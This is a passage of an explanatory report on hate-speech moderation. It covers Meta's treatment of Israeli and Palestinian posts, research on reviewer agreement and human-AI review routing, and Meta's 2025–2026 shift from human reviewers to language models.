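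The ratio of 1,049 to one comes from people who chose to respond, so it does not measure how unevenly Meta treated the two sides. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. Its request for cases may have spread mostly among Palestinians' supporters, and users whose posts stayed up had nothing to send. The organisation also judged posts by international standards of free expression, so some removals it considered unjustified could have been correct under Meta's rules.

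Most of the posts were in English, so unfamiliar Arabic dialects cannot explain most of the removals. Meta most often cited spam, even for comments such as "Ceasefire Now". It cited the hate-speech rule less often, but Human Rights Watch found that it had removed some criticism of the Israeli government under that rule. These cases are good evidence that Meta made many mistakes, but they cannot show how often it made them or whether lower thresholds caused them.

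In more than 300 cases, users also provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal the decisions, for instance because a button did not work. Some said they had stopped commenting or had changed their spelling to avoid further restrictions, and counts of removals do not include this lost speech.

### Hostile Hebrew posts that stayed up

By October 2023, Meta had built a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech but was not using it on Instagram. Warren and Sanders (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in a letter that the company had acknowledged internally that the classifier did not work adequately. Schechner and colleagues reported that Meta's tools sometimes had too little Hebrew data to work effectively.

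Lowering a threshold has no effect if the classifier is switched off, so Meta could apply the same 40% threshold to comments from Israel in every language and still have no automatic check for hostile speech in Hebrew on Instagram. Other filters may have caught some of this speech, which could explain why Meta saw improvement in Israel.

Palestinian groups complained that hostile Hebrew content stayed up while Meta removed Palestinian posts that its rules allowed. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights organisation, accused Meta of letting incitement to genocide in Hebrew spread unchecked. Without a classifier for hostile Hebrew content, Meta could plausibly have missed a lot of it, but 7amleh's accusation does not show how much. Human Rights Watch also received examples of anti-Palestinian comments that Instagram left up after users reported them, including "Make Gaza a parking lot", but it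 did not study such content systematically.

### What Meta changed and what outsiders can check

In its 2022 response to BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta committed to carrying out ten in full and four in part. It was still assessing six and declined to take further action on one. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that by November 2023 Meta had added Hebrew classifiers to better detect anti-Arab hate speech, but 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, called the effort "not very effective".

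Meta described the lower thresholds as temporary, but had not returned them to their earlier levels by 11 December 2023. In spring 2024, it told a coalition of digital-rights groups that it had lifted "most" of its temporary measures and that thresholds could vary by language, according to 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta's Letter* (2024). By December 2024, Meta had told the BBC that it had reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when it had done so.

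Outsiders have little data to test these claims. Meta disclosed that it removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million Hebrew and Arabic items in the nine days after the attack, but declined to separate them by language or market, according to The Intercept (2024). Warren and Sanders asked for separate figures on removals, appeals and reinstated posts, and for the share of removals that software had decided. Access Now's *Open Letter to Nick Clegg* (2024) asked how many classifiers Meta had in each language and how accurate they were.

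Separate totals alone would not reveal bias, because the two groups may differ in how much they post and how often they break the rules. In a better test, people who know the dialect would label random samples of removed and remaining posts in each language without seeing Meta's decisions. Meta already labels samples to estimate its worldwide precision, so it could publish similar estimates for Hebrew and the main Arabic dialects.

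The BBC compared public engagement figures for Facebook pages in the year before and the year after the attack. Engagement fell by 77% for 20 Palestinian news organisations but rose by 37% for 20 Israeli ones. It nearly doubled for 30 Arabic-language outlets based elsewhere, so the use of Arabic alone probably does not explain the Palestinian decline. Meta said that pages posting only about the war were more likely to lose engagement, and communications blackouts in Gaza may also have reduced it. The figures do not show how many posts Meta removed or demoted, or whether it was right to do so.

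BSR had also recommended in 2022 that Meta track hate speech by which group it targeted, because the company could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased during the fighting. In December 2025, Lujan, Rosen and Heinrich asked in their *Letter to Meta* what percentage of the posts left up under Meta's looser rules targeted Jews. Meta was still not tracking this when Benjamin Good testified in Australia in July 2026.

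## Experiments on dividing decisions between classifiers and reviewers

Sending a doubtful post to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more likely than the software to judge it correctly. This is not guaranteed with hate speech, because trained people often disagree about what counts as hate speech.

### How reliable reviewers are

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of its 15,383 training posts. In the test set, they disagreed on 405 of 950 disputed posts only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. A hate-speech rule relies on that distinction, so a platform's decision on such a post could depend on which reviewer saw it.

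Simple percentages can hide this disagreement. For *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated images of characters with human traits, two annotators agreed on 96% of the images. Few of the images were hateful, however, so the annotators would have agreed on most of them by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for this:

alpha = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

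Alpha was 0.56, which implies that the first two annotators would have agreed on about 91% of the images by chance alone. A third annotator judged two-thirds of the disputed images hateful. These figures imply that the first two had disagreed about nearly half of the images finally labeled hateful.

Agreement varies with the language and the annotators. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators gave both yes and no answers for 29% of English texts, 22% of Greek ones and 10% of French ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of anti-immigrant content on TikTok, agreement (alpha) was only 0.43. One annotator labelled 34–37% of items anti-immigrant, while the others labelled 16–29%. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that younger annotators tended to see less hate than other groups and older annotators more, perhaps because younger people are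 more used to abusive language online.

Agreement also depends on how the rule is worded. The annotators for *Explain the Flag* often disagreed with the texts' original labels, partly because the English and French source collections seem to have used a narrower definition of hate speech. Clear guidelines can help a good deal. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.82 on 10,193 tweets, after annotators received detailed guidelines and cultural training and answered a yes-or-no question. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators reached only 0.50 when choosing between hateful, offensive and neutral, but averaged 0.67 on whether a hateful tweet was violent. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Reviewers would agree almost perfectly on a rule that banned every post containing a listed slur, but they would also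 remove the post by the woman on the bus.

Figures from annotators may be too favourable, because most annotators work without a commercial moderator's quota. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, to delete or keep 100 news comments, half of them hateful. The 20 participants who saw the original wording took about 11 seconds per comment. They deleted 62% of the hateful comments and, judging by their overall accuracy of 79%, about 4% of the rest. The experiment did not vary the time allowed, so it cannot show how many of the missed comments they would have caught at a slower pace.

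### When a review is worth its cost

A platform can decide which posts to review by comparing the expected cost of each option. Let p be the probability that a post is hateful, C_fp the cost of removing a permitted post, C_fn the cost of leaving up a hateful one, R the cost of a review, and e the reviewer's error rate. Then

cost of removing = (1 − p) × C_fp

cost of leaving = p × C_fn

cost of reviewing = R + e × [(1 − p) × C_fp + p × C_fn]

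Suppose that wrongly removing a post is four times as bad as wrongly leaving one up (C_fp = 4 and C_fn = 1), and that R = 0.2. For a post with p = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 if the platform leaves it up and 2.8 if the platform removes it. Review by someone who makes no mistakes is the best option, with a loss of 0.2. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, the expected loss from review rises to 0.51, and leaving the post up without review is better.

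| Reviewer's error rate | Leave up without review | Send to the reviewer | Remove without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | p below 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 10% | below 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| 20% | below 0.63 | 0.63 to 0.88 | above 0.88 |
| 37.5% or more | below 0.80 | never | above 0.80 |

A less reliable reviewer should see fewer posts, and the platform should leave up most of the posts it no longer sends her. Her error rates for hateful and permitted posts may differ. If she erred as the *HateBuffer* participants did, missing 38% of hateful comments and deleting 4% of permitted ones, she should see posts with scores between about 0.46 and 0.86.

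How much weight to give each kind of error is a value judgment, and people targeted by hate speech may judge differently. If leaving up a hateful post were four times as bad as removing a permitted one, a perfect reviewer should see posts that the classifier scores between 0.05 and 0.80.

The rule also needs accurate, or well-calibrated, scores. If only 85% of the posts that score 0.97 are hateful, removing one automatically has an expected loss of 0.6. Even a reviewer who errs 10% of the time would reduce that to about 0.35, but the platform would never send her the post, because the inflated score makes review look unnecessary.

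When the queue is full, reviewing one post means not reviewing another, so R, the cost of a review, must include the lost review as well as the reviewer's time. If R rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the range of scores worth sending to a reviewer with a 10% error rate shrinks from 0.46–0.92 to 0.69–0.84. Reviews are most valuable at a score of 0.8, where removing a post and leaving it up have the same expected loss, but only if the platform is willing to remove posts without review. Otherwise, every unreviewed post stays up, and reviewers should start with the highest scores, much as in the simulated review team for Twitter.

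### Sending the uncertain posts

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing comments for human review. The first selects the comments a model scores as most toxic, a broader category than hate speech. The second selects those the model is least certain about, measured by p(1 − p), where p is the model's estimated probability that a comment is toxic. This measure is largest when p = 0.5. They trained models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia discussions and on about a million comments from some 50 news sites. A simulated reviewer who made no mistakes saw between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, and the models decided the rest.

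The accuracy of the combined system is

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong

One of the models was right about 92.3% of the Wikipedia comments. If reviewers saw 10% of the comments, and the model had been wrong about 40% of those, correcting its errors would raise combined accuracy to 96.3%. Reviewing comments that the model had already judged correctly would not raise accuracy.

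Kivlichan and colleagues report that sending reviewers uncertain comments, rather than the most toxic ones, raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. When reviewers had time to see many comments, however, sending the most toxic ones eventually corrected more mistakes per review. On the Wikipedia comments, changing which ones reviewers saw improved the combined system's ranking of toxic and non-toxic comments more than any change of model did. A platform might therefore gain more from reordering its review queue than from buying a better classifier.

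The advantage depends on using the model's uncertainty to identify the comments it is likely to get wrong, which is harder with unfamiliar material. On Wikipedia, the same model had a 97% chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. On the news sites, this fell to 78%, and the model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes somewhat less well. Its accuracy still rose to 96% because toxic comments were rarer there, and when they are rare, a model can be right about most comments by labelling nearly all of them non-toxic.

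Sending reviewers the comments scored closest to 0.5 is right only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Under the weighting in the example above, reviewers should concentrate on comments scored near 0.8.

A score near 0.5 can also have two causes. The model may not recognise a new code word, in which case a reviewer who knows it can classify the post. Or people may disagree about posts of that kind, in which case one more opinion does little to resolve the disagreement. Because the simulated reviewer was always right, the experiment treats both cases as equally worth reviewing.

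*Venire* (2024) describes a system that learns from moderation logs to predict which cases an online community's moderators are likely to disagree about, and sends those cases to a panel. Moderators who tried it while thinking aloud resolved difficult cases more confidently, though this does not show that their decisions were correct.

At R = 0.2, adding two reviewers to form a panel of three costs 0.4, which is more than they could save on any post in the example, even if all three made their mistakes independently. If both kinds of mistake counted five times as much, perhaps because the post had a large audience, a panel would be worthwhile for a post with p = 0.8 on which a single reviewer would be wrong 20% of the time.

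### Adjusting to a full queue

The number of posts and reviewers changes during the day, so fixed thresholds can send too many posts at one time and too few at another. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, developed a rule that takes the queue into account. Their model sorts posts into types, such as those containing a particular word, and estimates the harm from deciding a post of each type without review. It sends a post to the reviewers if

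weight × expected harm per period × number of periods people will view the post ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting

The longer the queue, the greater a post's expected harm must be for the rule to admit it for review. In one simulation, just over half of the posts of a borderline type were harmful, so deciding on them without review would be wrong about half the time. Most posts of the other type were harmless. The expected harm per period is about 0.35 for the borderline type and 0.08 for the other. If people view each post for 500 periods and the weight is 0.03, the rule admits a borderline post when at most five others are waiting, but a probably harmless post only when at most one other is waiting.

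The simulation had nine reviewers for 4,000 of every 5,000 periods and two for the rest. Even nine could not handle all the posts that arrived. The rule did almost as well as a benchmark that accounted for the limited staff. Five simpler policies, including using only software and trying to review everything, did much worse, and their losses generally grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in view.

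Lykouris and Weng also examined how the choice of posts for review affects what the software learns. In another simulation, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but a longer queue of other posts always took priority. Reviewers never saw the harmful type, so the software never learned to remove it. They solved this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the software had not yet learned to classify, even if reviewing another post would do more immediate good. A platform could do the same for new hateful codes, which a classifier may wrongly label harmless.

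Like Kivlichan and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers make no mistakes. They also assume that the harmfulness of each type stays constant, which is unrealistic for coded language.

### Letting people decide where to trust the model

People can decide in advance where the software may act, instead of reviewing individual posts. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) recruited 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords. The system reported a comment only if it contained a keyword the worker had chosen and the model judged it toxic. The researchers compared this method with using the model alone and with reporting every comment that contained a chosen keyword, as some Reddit moderators' tools do.

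The workers' rules were more precise than either alternative on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data. Even "you", which would have been useless as a simple filter, was a useful keyword because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary reference to another person.

The model was much weaker on Reddit comments. Even at a very high threshold, only 58% of its reports were correct. The workers' rules improved on this but did no better than reporting every comment that contained a chosen keyword. Showing workers the words that most influenced the model made the results slightly worse, apparently because it led them to choose common swear words that also appear in harmless comments.

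The experiment measured how many reports were correct and how many toxic comments they caught. The system took no action on comments the rules did not cover, so moderators who want to find most hate speech would need another way to search those comments.

### When reviewers follow the model

Reviewers on a real platform may see the software's suggestion before they decide, and automation bias can lead them to accept it too readily. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made the workers more confident but not faster. The workers often adopted the suggestions, so their labels came to resemble the model's.

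When reviewers defer to the software's suggestions, the case for human review weakens most on doubtful posts, where a platform needs review most. Suppose a reviewer working alone errs on 10% of doubtful posts, and the software's suggestions are wrong on 30% of them. If she accepts the suggestion without thinking in half of the cases, her error rate doubles to 20%. A platform that sends reviewers the posts its software is least certain about should therefore consider hiding the suggestion until they have made their own judgment.

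Changing what the software shows can also help. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI", which presents evidence for and against the possible answers instead of recommending one. The participants were people reporting potentially illegal content, not moderators. The approach reduced over-reliance and serious misclassification when the software was wrong, but did not prevent every kind of error or reliably improve the reasons people gave in their reports.

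In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested whether explanations make working moderators faster. Structured explanations made them 7.4% faster, which would save about two seconds on a 30-second decision. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and moderators often ignored them.

### Comparing language models with people

Researchers usually test language models against human labels, so the results depend on how accurate those labels are. If a model classifies 90% of posts correctly, human annotators classify 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on only 74% of posts (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The model's measured accuracy would then be 74%, lower than the annotators' true accuracy of 80%. A model that had learned the annotators' mistakes would score higher even if it were no more accurate.

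A test favours the model if annotators see the model's answers before labelling the test posts. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, scoring the model against labels made with its help raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some categories. Meta's claim that its language models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers is therefore hard to judge without knowing who labelled the test posts and whether they had seen the models' answers.

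*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used a safer method to test language models that can also read images. Two of its authors independently judged posts from Bluesky, a social network, using both the text and the pictures. Their labels also allow a check on Bluesky's existing combination of software and human moderators. Of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, they judged 83.7% unsafe and the rest safe. In a random sample of posts, 2.7% were unsafe. These figures cover many kinds of harm, so they do not give an error rate for hate speech.

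Tonneau and colleagues' test of GPT-5.1 on hateful tweets is more directly relevant, but they did not examine whether reviewers and the model would do better together.

### The cost to reviewers

The burden of a review includes its effect on the reviewer. Park and colleagues cite research that links regular exposure to abusive content with distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and some moderators quit because of it. Earlier experiments found that blurring images or showing them in grey could improve moderators' mood without reducing their accuracy. It is harder to make text less distressing to review, because the harm comes from its meaning.

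*HateBuffer* tries to do this by changing hateful comments before moderators see them. It hides the targeted group's name and uses a language model to paraphrase offensive expressions more mildly. Park and colleagues divided 80 participants into four equal groups. The first saw the original comments, the second saw them with the target hidden, the third saw them with milder wording, and the fourth saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

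| | Original | Target hidden | Milder wording | Both, with originals on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood before and after (−24 to 24) | 12.0 → 2.0 | 10.7 → 2.7 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 10.4 → −0.3 |
| Fatigue before and after (−28 to 54) | 2.6 → 9.1 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 3.8 → 10.5 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

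Everyone felt worse after less than half an hour on average, and altering the text had no clear effect on mood or fatigue. But participants who saw altered comments rated the hateful ones as less severe. Three-quarters of those who saw milder wording said it had protected their well-being, and some participants said the alterations kept them from absorbing the commenters' opinions.

One possible explanation is that the milder wording made the task take 44% longer, so participants spent more time thinking about each attack. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit, and a single session cannot show whether the changes would prevent harm over months of full-time work.

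The differences in accuracy and recall were not statistically significant either. Hiding the target still seems risky for hate speech, because a reviewer needs to know whom a comment attacks to apply the rule. Letting her reveal the target avoids this problem but takes more time. If R consisted only of reviewers' time, a 44% increase in that time would narrow the range of posts worth sending to a reviewer with a 10% error rate from 0.46–0.92 to 0.53–0.89.

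### Whether users trust a person more

Users may also care who made a decision, even if it is correct. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites research by Ozanne and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to question an AI moderator's fairness and accountability when the content was ambiguous. This suggests that platforms would lose little trust by using software for obvious cases, and would gain most from human review of ambiguous posts, where it is also most likely to improve accuracy.

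*Lost in Moderation* adds that repeated mistakes can damage trust over the long term, especially among creators from marginalised groups. Telling these creators that a person was involved may make a decision more acceptable at first, but if the reviewer only approves the software's suggestions, the creators will keep losing the same kinds of posts.

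## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models, 2025–2026

Meta first used language models to shorten its reviewers' queue. In May 2025, Meta reported that it had trained such models on its Community Standards, the rules for Facebook and Instagram, and was using them to take posts out of the queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. It also said the models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", but did not say which.

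When a model clears a reported post from the review queue, the post stays up, so the only possible mistake is missing a violation. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and a model clears 500, including five hateful ones. Reviewers then have half as many posts to read, and the hateful share of their queue rises from 10% to 19%, but nobody at Meta has read the five hateful posts that the model cleared.

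### From tests to half of all review requests

In December 2025, Meta reported that newer models had beaten both its existing software and its reviewers in a test on detecting fake celebrity accounts. It planned to move to such models over the next few years. People would do less of the easily automated review and concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult areas. Hate speech could fall into either category, because a plain insult containing a slur is much easier to judge than satire.

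Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that it would rely less on outside vendors as it deployed the new systems. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta uses thousands of contractors but did not say how many would lose their work, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

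The test results in the announcement were impressive, but none concerned hate speech. The models caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. A model or reviewer can often check a suspected fake shop or stolen celebrity photograph against facts outside the post, such as the real shop's web address, but there is no such check for whether a joke about immigrants is an attack on them.

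On 25 June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. It cited four people familiar with the plans, according to iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta aimed to cut human review further by the end of the year, with reductions of more than 90% for some types of content.

Accounts of the article disagree about when the first half was replaced. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* and UDN's *Meta加速AI取代人工內容審查 藉年省數十億美元抵銷龐大AI支出* both date it to "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is almost certainly right, because in December 2025 Meta said it was still testing the advanced models, and it did not say it was beginning to deploy them until March 2026.

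This was fast for a change that Meta had expected to take years. Meta had also promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the models consistently did better than its existing systems in all its tests. It could have kept that promise if most of the replaced requests were simple ones, like the harmless reports that models were already clearing in 2025. The one-half figure covers advertisements as well as posts, and the accounts include no separate share for hate speech.

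The *Financial Times*' sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its aim was better enforcement. Saving money was a concern across the company. A week before the March announcement, Reuters had reported plans for layoffs that could affect at least 20% of staff, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Reuters later described a plan to shrink many teams by 60%, as quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, though this plan was not specific to content review. The change could both save money and improve moderation, so Meta's motive does not show whether the models are more accurate.

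### Applying a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a rule only from labelled examples, so if the rule changes, the company has to retrain it on new labels. A language model can read the policy text along with the post, then generate an answer such as "violates" or "does not violate", with a reason if needed. When Meta loosened its hate-speech rule in January 2025, a classifier trained on earlier removals would have kept scoring some newly allowed posts as likely violations. A language model could in principle apply the new wording on the day it took effect.

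The model can also draw on the huge amount of text it was trained on. It may recognise the name of a satirical magazine, or the meaning of three pairs of brackets around a surname, without having seen a labelled example. The policy can state that people may repeat a slur to condemn it, and the model can use the rest of a post to identify when someone is doing so, as with the woman who quoted a slur she heard on a bus.

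Controlling a model through the wording of its instructions has its own risks. An overly broad definition may have caused some of GPT-5.1's false positives in Tonneau and colleagues' test. A careless phrase in a model's instructions can affect millions of decisions, far more than one in a single reviewer's notes. A model can also give a fluent but false reason for a decision, for instance by citing something the post's author never wrote.

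### What past decisions carry over

Meta's models rely on the written policy and, according to The Decoder, were also trained on past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained on people's decisions can make fewer mistakes than they do when their mistakes are random.

Suppose a model learns the most common answer from reviewers' past decisions. If 80 of 100 reviewers judge a kind of post correctly, the model will judge such posts correctly every time, and the error rate will fall from 20% to zero. If 60 of the 100 mistake a Palestinian idiom for a threat, the model will always treat it as a threat, and the error rate will rise from 60% to 100%. Training on past decisions can therefore remove the mistakes of tired or hurried reviewers while making errors from shared misunderstandings more frequent. BSR had suspected such a misunderstanding in Meta's Arabic moderation.

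Old decisions also reflect the rules in force when reviewers made them. In 2024, reviewers correctly removed some posts that Meta has permitted since January 2025. If Meta left those decisions in the training data, they would conflict with the written policy, and the model might follow either.

The training data included reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Those decisions are probably more reliable than first decisions, because someone has reviewed the post a second time. But most appeals presumably come from people whose posts Meta removed, so the appeals data would include few attacks that Meta wrongly left up. A model trained mainly on appeals would learn more about avoiding wrongful removals than about finding hate speech that reviewers missed.

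When models take over more reviews, reviewers also make fewer decisions that the models can learn from. As in Lykouris and Weng's simulation, the models may never learn to recognise a new kind of attack unless Meta sends reviewers a random sample of the posts the models have cleared.

### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta's main evidence is two figures. It told the *Financial Times* that in tests since March, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. In November it gave the *Guardian* the same figures, attributing them to its "latest tests". As Harrison Dupré quotes the statement, the models make fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content".

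Meta does not define "mistake", and the meaning of its claim depends on the definition. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 posts, 1,000 break the rules. Reviewers find 700 of them and wrongly remove 100 permitted posts. If the models find 10% more violations, they find 770. The number of permitted posts they remove depends on which measure of mistakes is 13% lower.

| Who decides, and what "mistakes" means | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision |
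|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 700 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Models, if mistakes are wrongful removals | 770 | 87 | 89.8% |
| Models, if mistakes are the share of removals that are wrong | 770 | 94 | 89.1% |
| Models, if mistakes are all wrong decisions | 770 | 118 | 86.7% |

In the last row, the reviewers made 400 wrong decisions, of which 100 were wrongful removals and 300 were missed violations. The models made 348 wrong decisions, 13% fewer. They missed only 230 violations but made 118 wrongful removals, 18% more than the reviewers. Under this definition, Meta's claim could be true even if the models removed more content that broke no rule. Meta's wording fits the first two definitions better, but does not exclude the third.

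The improvement would be modest even under the most favourable reading. If reviewers wrongly removed 20 of every 100 borderline posts that the rules permit, the models would wrongly remove about 17. That reduction would be worthwhile on a platform of Meta's size, but it is much smaller than the gains in Meta's examples from other policy areas.

An average can also hide large differences between those areas. If sexual solicitation accounted for a fifth of the reviewers' mistakes in the tests, a 60% reduction there would cut the total by 12%. To reach 13%, the models would then need to make only about 1% fewer mistakes under all the other rules combined, and they could still do worse than people on hate speech. Meta has not said whether the average includes the solicitation result, so this example shows only that the average is compatible with very different results for hate speech.

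It is also unclear which model Meta tested. According to The Decoder's account of the *Financial Times* article, Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and user support but had recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. If the figures came from Gemini, they may not hold for Muse Spark, even with the same policy and training examples. Two models can have the same average accuracy and still make different mistakes, for example in Turkish or on reclaimed slurs.

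### What Meta has not published

Meta has not published the test posts, their languages, or separate results for hate speech, nor has it explained how it decided which answers were correct. It says that before deployment it compares a model's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If those reviewers' decisions also served as the correct answers in the tests, the tests probably compared the models with ordinary reviewers, many of whom work to a quota. The result would then show that a model's decisions match those of Meta's experts more often than a hurried contractor's do, but it would not reveal mistakes that the experts and the model share.

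Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could help people whose languages had no classifier, such as Hebrew speakers, who had none for hostile speech in 2021. But a system that covers a language may still judge posts in it badly, and the figure doesn't account for dialects.

The precision figures in Meta's regular reports combine all its rules, so they don't show precision for hateful conduct alone. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credits language models with one fall in prevalence, that of adult nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta mentions no change for hateful conduct.

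The AI tools that Meta is introducing to help measure prevalence could also hide some moderation mistakes. If the same model, or a similar one, both moderates posts and labels the samples used to measure prevalence, it will miss the same kinds of content in both tasks. For example, it could fail to recognise an antisemitic code, leave the post up and then label it harmless, so reported prevalence would not rise however many people saw the post. Having people label even part of the sample would reveal such mistakes, but Meta has not said how much of the labelling people will still do.

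### What employees describe

Some Meta employees dispute that the change has gone well. According to The Decoder, one told the *Financial Times* that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid change. Heise also reports that insiders complained of inadequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denied.

The *Guardian* published further interviews with employees on 25 November 2026. The employees said the systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts they should have left up. One called the situation "really a mess" and described trying to contact other teams about a problem and finding that Meta had disbanded them. Accounts of the interviews differ on how far the remaining teams had shrunk. Harrison Dupré writes that some have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while HuffPost Greece's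 *Meta* reports cuts of half or two-thirds, which would leave some with a third.

If language models take over half of the posts, a review team cut by half may have less time for each remaining post, because the models may have taken the posts that were quicker to review. Suppose a team spends ten seconds on each of 50 easy posts and 50 seconds on each of 50 difficult ones, or 3,000 seconds in all. If models take all the easy posts, they save the team 500 seconds, a sixth of the total. If Meta then halves the team, the remaining reviewers have 30 seconds for each difficult post instead of 50. Their decisions could get worse even if the models handled every easy post correctly.

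Employees also said that users now found it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. One said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anyone who could help, particularly with a complicated case. Meta replied that users can appeal, and the *Financial Times* reported that humans usually decide those appeals. Users' formal rights may therefore be unchanged, but fewer people may be available to look at difficult cases.

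A user's first contact may now be with software too. In March, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that can show people why the company removed their posts and how to appeal. It usually answers within five seconds. This could help users who would otherwise never find the appeal button. Meta says most people who gave feedback were positive, but it does not say how many wrongly removed posts the assistant helped restore.

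The employees' accounts are anonymous, and the published versions contain no error rates. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reason to criticize the change, and those who handle complaints see far more mistakes than correct decisions. But employees in several teams would be among the first to notice a problem that doesn't show up in a worldwide average. Their complaint about languages other than English also fits earlier evidence on classifiers. That complaint is a good reason to ask for results by language, but it does not show that the models are worse than the reviewers they replaced.

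Reports of wrongly removed accounts are even weaker evidence. Researchers counted more than twice as many affected accounts on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, according to HuffPost Greece, but such counts depend on who reports a case and include removals under many rules. In October 2026, Meta wrongly removed the account of No Kings, an American protest movement. The company attributed the mistake to a system that reacts to spikes in activity, so the case is not evidence about how language models judge hate speech.

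### Oversight and human rights

The Oversight Board's co-chairs cautiously welcomed the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues argued that better models could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also hoped the change would spare reviewers some of the worst material.

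They worried most that language models would in effect decide what people may say without human rights necessarily being central to those decisions. They noted that AI systems still handle sarcasm, humour and coded language poorly, and that such failures could be disastrous in a crisis. They urged Meta to regularly audit how the models actually perform, use human corrections to retrain them, and publish its test results, including those for different cultures and conflict zones. The Board later invited public comments on principles for such models.

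The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil liberties, has also analysed the human-rights effects of moderation by language models. One of its concerns is that many platforms use models built by a few companies, so a flaw in one model could restrict the same speech in many places. Meta's move from Gemini to Muse Spark reduces its dependence on a competitor, but a flaw in Muse Spark could still affect both Facebook and Instagram.

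Concentrating decisions in one model also affects appeals within a single company. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 100 posts and every affected user appeals. If a different reviewer decides each appeal and independently errs 20% of the time, about 80 of the posts will be restored. If the model that removed them decides again from the same text and policy, it will probably repeat most of its mistakes and restore far fewer. When a model made the first decision, an appeal to a person is therefore more useful than their relative accuracy suggests, because the person is less likely to make the same mistake. This benefit shrinks if reviewers see the model's answer and defer to it.

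### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

TikTok also planned to cut moderation staff in 2025. It planned to close its Berlin trust and safety team of about 150 people, and later that year it put several hundred similar jobs at risk in London. Unlike Meta, which is cutting its use of outside vendors, TikTok planned to move some of the work to contractors and other offices as well as to software. People elsewhere would therefore still do some of the review, though they might know less about German or British slang and politics.

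The German union ver.di organised strikes in Berlin. In Britain, the Communication Workers Union argued that TikTok was replacing experienced moderators with immature AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, questioned whether the cuts would endanger users. The unions were defending their members' jobs, but BSR had made the same argument about local knowledge with regard to Arabic dialects.

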